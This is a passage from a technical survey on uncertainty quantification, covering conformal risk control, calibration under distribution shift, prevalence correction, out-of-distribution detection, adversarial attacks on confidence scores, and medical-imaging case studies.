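|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 0.001 | 0.049 | 49 |
| 50 | 999 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 1,999 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 1 |
| 50 | 9,999 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 9 |

With B = 50 and 999 cases, the term for the unseen case equals the limit on average loss, so the held-out loss must be exactly zero. With fewer than 999 cases, no setting passes and the hospital has to flag everyone. In general, the rule requires at least B/α − 1 cases, so a harm ten times as severe requires about ten times as many cases for the same limit.

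At the rate in Burnside's data, 999 examinations would include only about ten cancers. The rule has to flag all ten, so the threshold is the lowest probability the network gave to any of them. If the network gave one of the ten a 0.01% probability of cancer, the hospital would have to flag nearly everyone.

### What the average leaves out

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the guarantee is an average over both new cases and possible samples of held-out cases, but a hospital has only one sample. If many hospitals each set their threshold at the lowest score among ten held-out cancers, they would miss 9% of later cancers on average, but about one hospital in nine would miss more than 20%. About a third would exceed the miss rate of about 10% that the target of 0.05 allows in Burnside's population.

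As with calibration, a subgroup can do much worse than the average. Among 10,000 women, an average cost of 0.05 per woman allows ten missed cancers, and all ten could be among the 500 women with a family history in the earlier example.

Angelopoulos and Bates note that the basic sets tend to have too little set coverage in hard subgroups and too much in easy ones. Adaptive prediction sets reduce this problem by using a different score, the total probability of all labels from the most probable down to the true one. In the scan above, that score is 95% if the true label is "benign lump". A hospital can also calibrate each group separately if it has enough held-out cases for each.

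### Severity-controlled sets for medication

Conformal risk control can also use a loss that distinguishes between degrees of error. Gu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Severity-Controlled Prediction Sets for Medication Recommendation*, apply it to lists of recommended drugs. They measure the severity of omitting a prescribed drug by its distance from the closest drug on the list. Distance is measured in the Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical classification, a tree that groups medicines by the organ they act on, their use and their chemistry. Severity is 0 if the prescribed drug is on the list, 0.25 if the closest drug is one level away, and 1 if the two share no group in the tree. A patient's loss is the average severity over the drugs they were prescribed. If a list includes three of a patient's four drugs and a drug one level away from the fourth, the loss is 0.25/4, or about 0.06.

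The researchers tested the method on records from a Boston hospital, with 3,826 held-out patients and 300 drug classes. A language model fine-tuned for the task scored the drugs.

| Target severity | Measured severity | Drugs on the list | Prescribed drugs included | Listed drugs that were prescribed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.122 | 28.5 | 81% | 32% |
| 0.25 | 0.244 | 16.4 | 66% | 44% |
| 0.35 | 0.347 | 11.7 | 55% | 52% |

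Gu and colleagues also measured the effect of chance in small held-out samples. With a target of 0.25, they drew 100 samples of each size (25, 50 and 100 patients). The average severity was below the target at every size, but severity exceeded the target for 13% of the samples of 25, 19% of the samples of 50 and 28% of the samples of 100. The share rises with sample size because the B/(n + 1) term shrinks from 0.038 to 0.010, which leaves less margin below the target. Without that term, severity exceeded the target for 38% to 41% of the samples.

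The method's advantage is that a developer can set the threshold directly from a severity target. It does not produce better lists of a given length. A rule based on the share of omitted drugs gave identical lists when the researchers matched it to the same average length, because both rules move a single threshold on the same scores. Listing the 16 highest-scoring drugs for each patient gave a severity of 0.221, lower than the 0.244 for the method's lists, which averaged 16.4 drugs.

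The loss also does not count the harm of recommending an unsuitable drug, so a list of all 300 classes would have a loss of zero. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the relation between distance in the classification and clinical harm needs further study.

### Losses that can rise as the set grows

A loss that counts false alarms as well as misses violates the condition that more caution never raises the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the rule's expected loss can then exceed its target by almost any amount up to the maximum loss. This can happen because a search through many settings may find a bad one that meets the target by luck. Suppose 100 settings each have a true average loss of 0.5 and, independently, a 1% chance of passing a target of 0.1 on the held-out cases. The rule will choose one of them 63% of the time, so its expected loss is at least 0.32.

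One remedy replaces the loss at each setting with the largest loss at any setting that is at least as cautious. This restores the guarantee but does not work for screening, because the most cautious setting flags everyone. The new loss for a healthy woman is therefore at least 1 at every setting, and no target below about 0.99 can be met.

Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, instead calculate how far the search can mislead. They assume independent cases, m possible settings, losses between 0 and B, and a most cautious setting that meets the target on average. The expected loss then exceeds α by at most

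D = B√(ln(2m)/(2n)) + B/(2√(2n ln(2m))).

With 100 settings and B = 1, D is 0.056 for 1,000 cases and 0.018 for 10,000. Doubling the number of settings raises both figures by less than 10%. With B = 50, reducing D to 0.05 would take about 3.2 million cases. Aldirawi and colleagues prove that the excess can shrink as slowly as √(ln(m)/n) under this rule, though another rule might shrink it faster.

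A developer can keep the expected loss within α by aiming for α − D, provided that the most cautious setting meets this lower target. The researchers tried this on object detection in photographs, using a target of 0.33 and 3,000 random splits of the data. Their loss combined missed objects with a penalty for reporting too many.

| Method | Splits above the target | Average detections |
|---|---|---|
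| Standard rule | 48% | 5.1 |
| Largest loss at any more cautious setting | 2% | 12.6 |
| Target lowered by D | 1% | 8.7 |

The theorem probably does not cover this success, because the formula gives a lowered target of about 0.29 and even the most cautious setting had an average loss of about 0.32.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, derives a correction from how stable the choice of setting is. Let β be the amount by which the average loss on a case rises when that case is left out of choosing the setting. If the procedure would keep the expected loss at or below α − β when applied to the n held-out cases plus the new one, then applying it to the n held-out cases alone keeps the expected loss on the new case at or below α. For losses that never rise as the setting becomes more cautious, the standard rule has β = 0, which gives the original guarantee.

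Angelopoulos applied this to a classifier that may abstain, where raising the confidence threshold can raise the error rate among answered cases. On ImageNet, with 1,000 held-out images and a target accuracy of 90%, the estimate of β was 0.006. The correction raised accuracy from just below 90% to slightly above it. Learn-then-Test, an older method whose limit holds for at least 90% of samples of held-out images instead of on average, was much more conservative.

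The correction has two weaknesses. The estimate of β comes from resampling the held-out cases, and Angelopoulos leaves a proof of its reliability to future work. β is also an average over all cases, including those the classifier does not answer. If the classifier answers 60% of cases and β is 0.006, its accuracy on those answers can be one percentage point too low.

### Sets too large to use

The set "cancer or no cancer" is always correct and tells the doctor nothing. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, found a similar problem with polyp outlines. When they limited the missed share of polyp pixels to 1%, the software wrongly marked up to 80% of the healthy pixels. They therefore included the choice of threshold in training:

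1. Split each batch of training images in half.
2. On one half, find the threshold that keeps the missed share within the target.
3. On the other half, measure the false positives at that threshold.
4. Adjust the network to reduce them, taking into account that each adjustment also moves the threshold.

After training, the developer sets the final threshold on fresh held-out images, because the guarantee requires a fixed network. On average, the method reduced false positives by 23% to 42%, depending on the target, while the missed share stayed within its limit. If 80% of healthy pixels were marked before, a 42% reduction would still leave 46% marked.

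A classifier can also abstain on difficult cases and give prediction sets only for the rest. Choosing which cases to accept can break exchangeability, because a threshold based only on held-out cases depends on them but not on the new case. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) offers two solutions. The first includes the new case's confidence score when setting the acceptance threshold, which keeps the guarantee exact but requires a new calculation for every case. The second reuses fixed thresholds with a safety margin, and its limit on expected loss holds with probability 1 − δ over the held-out samples.

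Xu and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of eyes graded for diabetic damage, and the two performed almost identically. With δ = 0.05, the reusable version had an average loss of 0.096 on accepted CIFAR-10 images, against a target of 0.1, and its sets averaged 2.5 labels. On the eye photographs, the average loss was 0.094 and the sets averaged 2.6 of the five grades. Sets of that size may be too vague for deciding on treatment. The guarantee doesn't cover rejected cases, which still need a person or another model.

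### Limiting the worst losses

A limit on average loss allows a few people to bear very large losses. The table compares two invented policies for 1,000 women.

| Policy | Missed cancers | False alarms | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 99 | 0.149 | 5.9 |
| B | 0 | 149 | 0.149 | 1.0 |

The last column is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level 0.99. At level δ, CVaR is the average loss over the worst 1 − δ share of cases. For a loss L, it equals the lowest value, over all numbers t, of

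t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/(1 − δ).

For any fixed t, this expression is at least as large as the CVaR, so any upper bound on it also bounds the CVaR. Yeh and colleagues choose t from separate data, then apply conformal risk control to t + max(L − t, 0)/(1 − δ) instead of the loss.

Their method can handle the full cost matrix of the running example. It allows losses to rise with caution in some cases and fall in others, provided that t is at least the largest loss at the most cautious setting. Flagging everyone gives a loss of at most 1 per woman, so t can be 1. False alarms then add nothing to max(L − t, 0), and a missed cancer adds 49. To keep the average loss in the worst 1% of cases within 5, the hospital needs at least 1,224 held-out cases with no misses, because 1 + 4,900/1,225 = 5. This is the same as limiting missed cancers to one in 1,225 women. When there is only one kind of severe harm,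 controlling CVaR is therefore equivalent to limiting how often that harm happens, and it requires just as many cases.

CVaR is more informative when losses vary in size. Yeh and colleagues tested it on a battery that buys and sells electricity, limiting the average of the worst 10%, 5% or 1% of financial losses. All the methods they compared stayed within the limits, and accounting for the threshold during training improved a score based mainly on profit by 7.2% to 22.6%. But they based the largest possible loss on their training and validation data, so a price spike beyond anything in those data could cause a larger loss than they assumed.

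Gu and colleagues use CVaR within each patient, averaging the severity over the worst-matched quarter of the patient's drugs. At a target of 0.25, this increased the average list length from 16.4 to 40.8 drugs. The guarantee still applies to the average over patients, so a few patients could have severe mismatches for most of their drugs.

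## Unfamiliar inputs and deliberate attacks

Sensoy and colleagues rotated an image of a handwritten "1" from MNIST in steps up to 180 degrees and used LeNet to classify each version. The network classified the digit correctly with high confidence after small rotations. It also had high confidence when it labeled the digit a 7 between 70 and 100 degrees and a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees. The researchers argue that the network should have treated the images between 60 and 130 degrees as unlike anything in its training data.

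The softmax function cannot express this, because its outputs always add up to one over the ten known digits. Even if every logit is low, the outputs depend only on the differences between logits. A screening network given a scan of a knee would also divide all its probability between "cancer" and "no cancer". Confidence can even grow as an input moves away from the training data. The last layer multiplies the features by fixed weights, so if an image's features are three times as large, its logits are about three times as far apart. With two classes, increasing the gap from 2.2 to 6.6 raises confidence from 90% to 99.9%. Evidential training raised the entropy of predictions on unfamiliar images, but evidential classifiers also divide all their probability among known classes.

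### How new inputs can differ

The simplest distribution shift is label shift, which Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) define in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* as a change in the class frequencies, P(y), while the appearance of each class, P(x | y), stays the same. This definition suits medicine, where a disease causes its symptoms. Cancer may be five times as common in a specialist clinic as in a screening programme, yet look the same on a scan.

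Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same, as when a hospital starts to see more women with dense breast tissue. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) points out that a flexible model may still do well, because the relation it learned has not changed. But it will do badly on kinds of input that were too rare in training for it to learn that relation. Researchers usually count blur and scanner noise as covariate shift too, although this is accurate only while the label can still be recovered from the image.

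An input can also belong to a class that was missing from the training data, such as a rare tumour. Adjusting the probabilities of the known classes cannot then produce the right label, so the developer has to detect such inputs and handle them separately.

### Correcting for a new prevalence

If only the prevalence of cancer has changed, a formula corrects the probabilities without retraining. Let π be the old prevalence and π′ the new one. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of cancer for a scan x at the old hospital are

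P(cancer | x) / P(healthy | x) = [P(x | cancer) / P(x | healthy)] × π / (1 − π).

The ratio in square brackets is the same at both hospitals, because cancers and healthy tissue look the same at both. Only the last factor changes, so

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

Suppose a network calibrated on a population where 5% of women had cancer gives a woman at a new hospital a 10% probability of cancer, or odds of 1 to 9. If the prevalence at the new hospital is 1%, the correction multiplies her odds by (1/99)/(1/19), or 0.19, which gives a probability of 2.1%. This is just above the 1/51 threshold, so flagging her has an expected cost of 0.98, compared with 1.04 for clearing her. With the uncorrected probability, these costs would be 0.9 and 5. Without the correction, the hospital would also flag every woman with an uncorrected probability between about 2% and 9.4%, all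 of whom should be cleared. With more classes, the developer multiplies each probability by the ratio of the new class frequency to the old one, then rescales the results to sum to one.

For two classes, the prevalence correction is Platt scaling with a = 1 and, here, b = −1.65, which temperature scaling cannot reproduce. In *RCAF for patient-level thyroid ultrasound malignancy prediction under leakage-free evaluation and calibration*, about 26% of the development cases were malignant, compared with 48% of the test cases. A temperature fitted to the development cases did not correct for this difference, but the prevalence correction reduced the ECE both overall and for malignant cases.

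*Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* shows how large the error can be. It tested the model's twelve outputs on patients from a separate hospital database. For aortic stenosis, which 5.1% of them had, the average prediction was 35 percentage points too high. Adding the log-odds of the training prevalence to each output, which required no local outcomes, reduced the average error over the twelve outputs from 25.1 to 1.4 points. By the formula above, this is the right correction for a model that behaves as if half of all patients had each condition, which class-weighted training can cause. The original error therefore probably came more from the training method than from the new hospital. Platt scaling fitted to local labels did better where local prevalence differed most from training prevalence.

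The correction can also do harm. *Reliability Assessment Framework Based on Feature Separability for Pathological Cell Image Classification* (2025) reports that it does not always improve cell classification, and suggests that the result may depend on the quality of the learned features and on how much cells of the same type vary. The formula assumes that the original probabilities were right for the old population, so any error in them carries over to the corrected probabilities.

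A hospital may not know its new prevalence. Lipton and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled cases. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of cancers and 10% of healthy women, and at the new hospital it flags 10.7% of everyone. Solving

0.8π′ + 0.1(1 − π′) = 0.107

gives a prevalence of 1%. The classifier can be biased or uncalibrated, as long as its confusion matrix (the table of how often it gives each label to each true class) is invertible. With two classes, this means only that it must flag cancers and healthy women at different rates. But the estimate needs many cases when the disease is rare. With 1,000 scans, chance typically changes the share flagged by about one percentage point and the estimated prevalence by 1.4 points, which is more than the prevalence itself. With 100,000 scans, the typical error in the prevalence is 0.14 points.

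The main alternative, expectation-maximisation, starts with a guess at the prevalence and uses it to correct every probability. The average of the corrected probabilities becomes the next guess, and the process repeats. Because the method relies on the probabilities themselves, poor calibration can make its estimates inaccurate. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports more accurate estimates than expectation-maximisation on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at several levels of calibration. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025) examined 30 medical image classification tasks and found that ignoring a change in prevalence could severely damage calibration, the choice of threshold and estimates of performance. It also found that the new prevalence could be estimated reliably without labels from the new site.

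### Calibration when the images change

No comparable formula exists for a change in appearance. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested classifiers on 16 kinds of image distortion at five intensities. Temperature scaling fitted to clean images gave a low ECE under slight distortion, but the ECE rose sharply as the distortion increased. Ensembles did best under strong distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reports similar results, with deep ensembles again doing best. Monte Carlo dropout had an ECE of 2.1% on CIFAR-10 and 25.1% on the most heavily corrupted version, while its accuracy fell from 94% to 58%.

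Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested networks for classifying satellite images. They trained only a final layer on top of each of 16 encoders, the parts of a network that compute features. Half of the encoders had learned from satellite or aerial images and most of the others from everyday photographs. They then added simulated clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images of four datasets, at five levels of severity. The table gives the average accuracy over the 16 encoders.

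| Corruption | Clean images | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 84% | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 84% | 66% | 47% |

Cloud at severity 5 covers the whole image, so low accuracy is expected, but confidence should have fallen too and did not. The average ECE was about 4% on clean images, but at cloud severity 5 it ranged from 32% to 82% across encoders, almost always because of overconfidence.

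Temperature scaling, fitted to 400 clean images per dataset, had no useful effect. At cloud severity 3, it changed the expected calibration error (ECE) from 40.0% to 40.3% for the encoders trained on satellite images, and from 24.1% to 25.1% for those trained on photographs. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 3.6% to 10.8%.

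A developer cannot choose the best-calibrated encoder from clean images either. Only about 54% of encoder pairs ranked in the same order by ECE on clean images and at cloud severity 3, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When ranked by accuracy, about 70% of pairs kept their order.

Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the encoders trained on satellite images were more overconfident because their features changed less under corruption, so the final layer's input showed little sign of the corruption. The evidence is a correlation across 15 encoders, and one of them, Panopticon, had stable features but was the least overconfident.

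As cloud severity rose, abstaining on the least confident 10% of images stopped improving accuracy. This measure exaggerates the failure because, at 15% accuracy, even a perfect selector would gain less than two percentage points by rejecting 10% of the images. The average gap to an ideal selector is more informative. It rose from 3.8 points on clean images to 18.7 at severity 3 and 20.1 at severity 5. A random ranking at the same average accuracies would have gaps of roughly 15, 37 and 28 points, so confidence still gave some indication of which answers were wrong, though much less than on clean images.

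Artificial corruptions may not represent how images change when a hospital gets different equipment. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts. Four of the tasks were medical, including mammograms from different scanners and tissue slides with different staining. In the chest X-ray task, the scanners, patients and disease prevalence all changed at once, so the prevalence formula alone would not have been enough.

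For single networks, adding photographs of textures, such as fabric or bark, to the images used for fitting the correction helped most. The photographs were unrelated to the tasks, and there was about one for every ten ordinary calibration images. With this addition, temperature scaling did at least as well as a more complicated method designed for shift, but calibration on familiar images often got worse. A single temperature applies to every image, so lowering confidence on new scans also lowers it on familiar ones. This could be harmful in screening, where raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 turns a 1% probability of cancer into 2.1%, which is enough to flag the woman.

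Ensembles improved calibration under shift whichever correction was used. The best approach applied temperature scaling to each member before averaging and left out the texture images, which often made ensembles worse. Networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were also better calibrated than those trained from scratch.

Lehmann and colleagues found a smaller benefit from ensembles, and for one encoder the ensemble's ECE was 2.7 percentage points worse than the single model's at the highest cloud severity. But their ensemble members were five final layers on the same encoder, so a corruption that distorted the encoder's output affected all five. Roschewitz and colleagues, by contrast, combined three separately trained networks.

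The correction can also depend on how far an input lies from familiar data. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested this for detecting objects around a car. Under corruption, ordinary corrections barely changed calibration, while versions that accounted for the density of the training data did consistently better. Roschewitz and colleagues found that a similar method gave a large gain on mammograms, had little effect on several tasks and worsened calibration in some tests on tissue slides.

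### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector gives each input a score, such as one minus the confidence or the distance from the training features, and treats inputs that score above a threshold as unfamiliar. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, researchers usually evaluate detectors by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), with plain confidence as the standard baseline.

A detector with a high AUROC can still be impractical if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 scans are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the ordinary scans. It will flag nine or ten unfamiliar scans and about 500 ordinary ones. Benchmarks often contain similar numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, which hides this problem.

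To improve detection, a developer can train the network on outliers, which are examples from outside the known classes, and reward it for spreading probability evenly across the known classes. This assumes that future unfamiliar inputs will resemble the outliers closely enough for the training to help. *GEM-FI*, by Mohammed, Daneshfar and Liò (2026), applies the idea to an evidential classifier, using artificially generated outliers. Its AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers was 0.951, compared with 0.893 for DAEDL, an evidential method that uses the density of the training data. The baselines were trained without such outliers, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the outliers from that of the new design.

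The even split also works poorly when costs are unequal, because the rule flags anyone at 50%. If an unreadable scan contains no information, the woman's actual probability is the prevalence, about 1% in Burnside's data, and the rule would clear her based on a failed test. Chow's rule, with the earlier referral cost of 0.3, would refer her. A detector should therefore trigger a referral or a repeat scan without changing the class probabilities.

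### Conformal prediction under shift

The guarantee of conformal prediction depends on exchangeability, which distribution shift breaks. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested this on corrupted ImageNet images with a target of 90% set coverage. The standard method's coverage was below the target and fell steadily as the corruption became more severe. Versions designed for shift did better, but the developer has to specify in advance the largest shift they should withstand. The guarantee no longer applies if the actual shift exceeds that limit, while setting the limit too high produces sets with more labels than necessary.

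Weighted conformal prediction handles covariate shift by weighting each held-out case by the ratio of its probability density in the new population to that in the old one. Suppose 10% of the held-out women have dense breast tissue, and the standard prediction sets omit the true label for 20% of them and 3.3% of the others. The overall omission rate is 5%, but it rises to 11.7% at a new hospital where half of the women have dense tissue. The method counts each held-out woman with dense tissue five times and each of the others 0.56 times, then enlarges the sets until the weighted omission rate is back at 5%.

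*Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) notes that the method requires an estimate of the ratio. This is easy to get for a single yes-or-no feature but hard for whole images. If the old data contain no scans from a new type of scanner, the ratio is infinite and no weighting can help. If only prevalence changes, the class-conditional sets described earlier need no weights, because each class has its own threshold and its appearance has not changed.

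Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, handles shift over time by adjusting the setting after each case:

new α = current α + γ × (target − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the set omitted the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the size of the steps. With a target of 5% and γ = 0.01, each omission lowers α by 0.0095 and makes later sets larger, while each success raises it by 0.0005. The changes balance when one set in 20 omits the true label.

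The method makes no assumption about how the data change, but it needs the true label soon after each prediction. A website that predicts clicks gets these labels within seconds, while a hospital may wait years to learn whether a woman it sent home had cancer. The guarantee also applies only to the average over a long period, so needlessly large sets later can offset a run of omissions just after a new scanner arrives.

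### Attacks on the confidence score

An attacker can alter an input slightly so that a network gives it the wrong label. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) cites evidence that attackers can lower the uncertainty estimate at the same time, and so evade a defence that rejects inputs with high uncertainty. The paper itself studies attacks that aim to change only that estimate, whether or not the label is right. These attacks distorted uncertainty more than attacks that also tried to change the label.

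*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) distinguishes over-confidence attacks, which lower the reported uncertainty, from under-confidence attacks, which raise it. An over-confidence attack can keep a wrong answer from reaching a human reviewer. An under-confidence attack sends correct answers to review. Five hundred needless referrals at 0.3 each would cost 150, as much as three missed cancers, and the extra work could delay review for women who need it. Galil and El-Yaniv showed that an attacker can do both without changing any predicted labels, which makes the attack hard for a user to notice.

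Unequal misclassification costs make a classifier more vulnerable to attack. If an attack lowers the classifier's estimate of a woman's probability of cancer from 3% to 1%, the most probable label remains "no cancer", but the hospital sends her home instead of flagging her. A test that checks only whether labels change would miss this attack.

Methods designed to measure uncertainty are vulnerable too. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) tested classifiers that output Dirichlet distributions. None resisted attacks meant to change the predicted label, and their uncertainty estimates no longer reliably identified wrong answers, even though the attacks had not targeted those estimates. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) found that small changes to images severely distorted a Bayesian neural network's uncertainty estimates and its ability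 to detect unfamiliar inputs. Making the network uncertain about familiar digits was easier than making it confident about unfamiliar images, though the network had only two layers of ten units.

### Certified robustness with unequal costs

The most common defence, adversarial training, includes altered inputs in the training data. It offers no proof that a stronger attack will fail. Certified methods do provide a proof, for changes up to a stated size. In randomized smoothing, the program adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a vote. Small changes to the image can shift the votes only by a limited amount. If the winning label has a share a of the votes and another label has a share b, the other label cannot win unless the change to the image is larger than

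(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the summed squared changes in pixel values.

An ordinary certificate must rule out every other label. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) concentrates on the errors that would do the most harm. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the votes are 60% "cancer", 38% "benign lump" and 2% "normal tissue". The ordinary certificate covers input changes only up to size 0.14, because "benign lump" is a close second. If the only intolerable outcome is "normal tissue", which would send the patient home, the certificate extends to 0.58. The paper also trains networks to enlarge this range, and reports a better trade-off between robustness and overall performance than existing methods on benchmark and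 medical data.

This protection usually reduces accuracy, because the network has to classify noisy images. The certificate also covers only small changes in pixel values, so it does not protect against a new scanner, a change in prevalence or a rotation as large as the one that turned the 1 into a 7. It applies to the winning label, whereas a screening decision depends on whether the probability of cancer exceeds 2%. A hospital could certify the decision by applying the minimum-expected-cost rule to each noisy copy and taking the vote between "flag" and "clear".

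## Results in medicine, driving and content screening

An uncertainty estimate can reduce harm only if it changes what happens to a case. Four recent studies applied such estimates to chest X-rays, ultrasound images, diagnostic interviews and faulty sensors. Two assigned misclassification costs. None tested what a doctor or operator did with the estimates, so any benefit from referring uncertain cases to a person is an assumption.

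### Medical images

A chest X-ray can show several conditions at once, so a classifier needs a separate probability for each. In *Multi-Pathology Chest X-Ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025) used 122,830 images from public collections and a convolutional network. The network detects four conditions: an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs (effusion), fluid in the lungs (edema) and something other than air filling part of a lung (consolidation). The classifier abstains when the entropy of a probability exceeds a threshold chosen on held-out images.

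Under the rule described in the paper, the classifier keeps an image if it is confident about at least one condition. An image with a 50% probability of edema could then go unseen by a radiologist because the classifier was confident that there was no effusion. But the results list a different rejection rate for each condition, so the team seems to have applied the threshold to each one separately. The table compares AUROC before and after rejection, which here measures how well the classifier distinguishes images with a condition from those without it.

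| Collection | Share rejected | Conditions with a higher AUROC | Change in AUROC (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PadChest | 15% to 36% | 3 of 4 | −0.4 to +3.2 |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | 25% to 46% | 1 of 4 | −5.3 to +2.2 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 1% to 3% | 4 of 4 | +0.1 to +0.5 |

On the NIH images, the classifier rejected between a quarter and almost half of the cases, and it ranked the rest less accurately for three of the four conditions. The default limit on rejections was 25%, so the thresholds did not carry over well to these images. However, the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose for all four conditions.

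The paper's figures for the four conditions give an average AUROC of 0.80 with entropy-based rejection, 0.79 with a method that abstains when a confidence interval includes 50%, and 0.79 without rejection. Its summary comparison lists these averages as 0.83, 0.81 and 0.79, which makes the gain from rejection look much larger than it is.

Entropy ignores misclassification costs. The rejection thresholds range from 0.58 to 0.69 nats. At 0.58, the classifier abstains only when the probability is between about 27% and 73%, and at 0.69 only between 46% and 54%. With the usual 50% boundary, it would therefore answer "no edema" for a patient with a 25% probability of edema instead of abstaining. At the costs of the running example, that answer has an expected cost of 12.5, against 0.75 for flagging the patient. Aperstein and colleagues describe missed conditions as one of the most critical risks,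 but they don't report how many the rejection rule prevented, whereas the tests of Risk-Calibrated Loss included a count of missed malignancies.

Evidential classifiers did poorly in a careful test on ultrasound. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared a complicated design with a simple one. The complicated design combined an evidential loss with an attention module, four expert subnetworks, a router that chooses between them and a gate that responds to uncertainty. The simple design had one ordinary block instead, with about the same number of parameters (2.4 million), and was trained with cross-entropy.

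The researchers trained both designs ten times on each of two collections, one with 4,403 images of five organ groups and the other with 16,520 images of three. Each collection had ten classes, such as benign and malignant breast lumps. They fitted a temperature for every network on a separate 5% of the images, so that both designs had their confidence corrected in the same way.

| Measure | Five groups, evidential | Five groups, simple | Three groups, evidential | Three groups, simple |
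|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.790 | 0.783 | 0.912 | 0.923 |
| ECE before temperature scaling | 5.1% | 7.8% | 5.7% | 1.7% |
| ECE after temperature scaling | 3.9% | 3.1% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Cross-entropy after temperature scaling | 0.427 | 0.376 | 0.137 | 0.087 |
| Area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) | 0.083 | 0.051 | 0.013 | 0.003 |
| AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images | 0.960 | 0.936 | 0.920 | 0.933 |

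The evidential design looked better calibrated on the first collection, but only before temperature scaling. The simple design was better at ranking its own errors among its least certain predictions, which a hospital needs when it refers the least certain cases. The differences in F1 score were too small to separate from chance variation between training runs.

The loss function seems to explain most of this. On the first collection, the team also trained the complicated design with cross-entropy. Its cross-entropy after scaling fell from 0.427 to 0.373, and the area under its risk-coverage curve fell from 0.083 to 0.052, almost the same as for the simple design.

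Song and colleagues computed all probabilities with the softmax, even for the evidential networks, and used neither the Dirichlet mean nor the total evidence. The audit therefore shows how the evidential loss affects the logits, but not whether total evidence would have guided referral better. Using the softmax may have helped the evidential networks. Their penalty applies to all the evidence and reaches full weight after ten passes through the data. At full weight, the formula of Shen and colleagues gives an optimal total evidence of one, ignoring class weights. With ten classes, even a certain diagnosis would then have a Dirichlet mean of only 2/11, or 18%.

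The evidential design was better at detecting fetal scans as unfamiliar (0.960 against 0.936), but the simple design had a slightly higher average for lung scans. Song and colleagues recommend the simple design only for familiar kinds of image.

They also tested the evidential networks trained on the first collection on 648 breast images from the second. The networks almost always recognised that the images showed a breast, but correctly classified them as benign or malignant only 59.5% of the time. Applying the old temperature raised the ECE from 18.3% to 19.4%. They did not test the simple design on these images.

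The figures within each collection may be too optimistic. The public data have no patient identifiers, so images of one patient could be in both the training and test sets. The training procedure oversampled rare classes and also gave them extra weight in the loss. This inflates their predicted probabilities, and a single temperature cannot undo it. The audit counts all mistakes equally, so it cannot show which design would do less harm.

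### Choosing questions by expected harm

A doctor can often reduce uncertainty by asking the patient another question. Several programs built on large language models choose the question expected to lower entropy the most. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction*, argue that this question can be the wrong one to ask. When a patient has chest pain, it might confirm that acid reflux is the most likely cause without settling whether a heart attack is still possible.

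Their program, CaRDI, returns a leading diagnosis and a list of alternatives that the doctor should keep in mind. The loss for one patient is

λ × (1 if the leading diagnosis is wrong, otherwise 0) + (1 − λ) × Ω,

where Ω is the share of the reference list of possible diagnoses that the program left out, with severe diseases counted double. The main experiments use λ = 0.5. Suppose the reference list gives reflux a weight of 0.6, a heart attack 0.3 and a strained muscle 0.1. Doubling the heart attack makes the total 1.3. If the program correctly puts reflux first but omits the heart attack, Ω is 0.6/1.3 and the loss is 0.23. If it omits the strained muscle instead, the loss is 0.04.

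CaRDI has no access to the reference list during the interview, so it estimates the loss from the probability that each disease is the main diagnosis and the probability that each belongs on the list. After each answer, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' theorem. It then adds a margin from conformal prediction to the estimated loss, based on how far its estimates fell short of the actual loss on held-out cases. To decide whether to continue, it simulates possible questions and answers, and asks another question only if the expected fall in the loss is worth the cost of asking.

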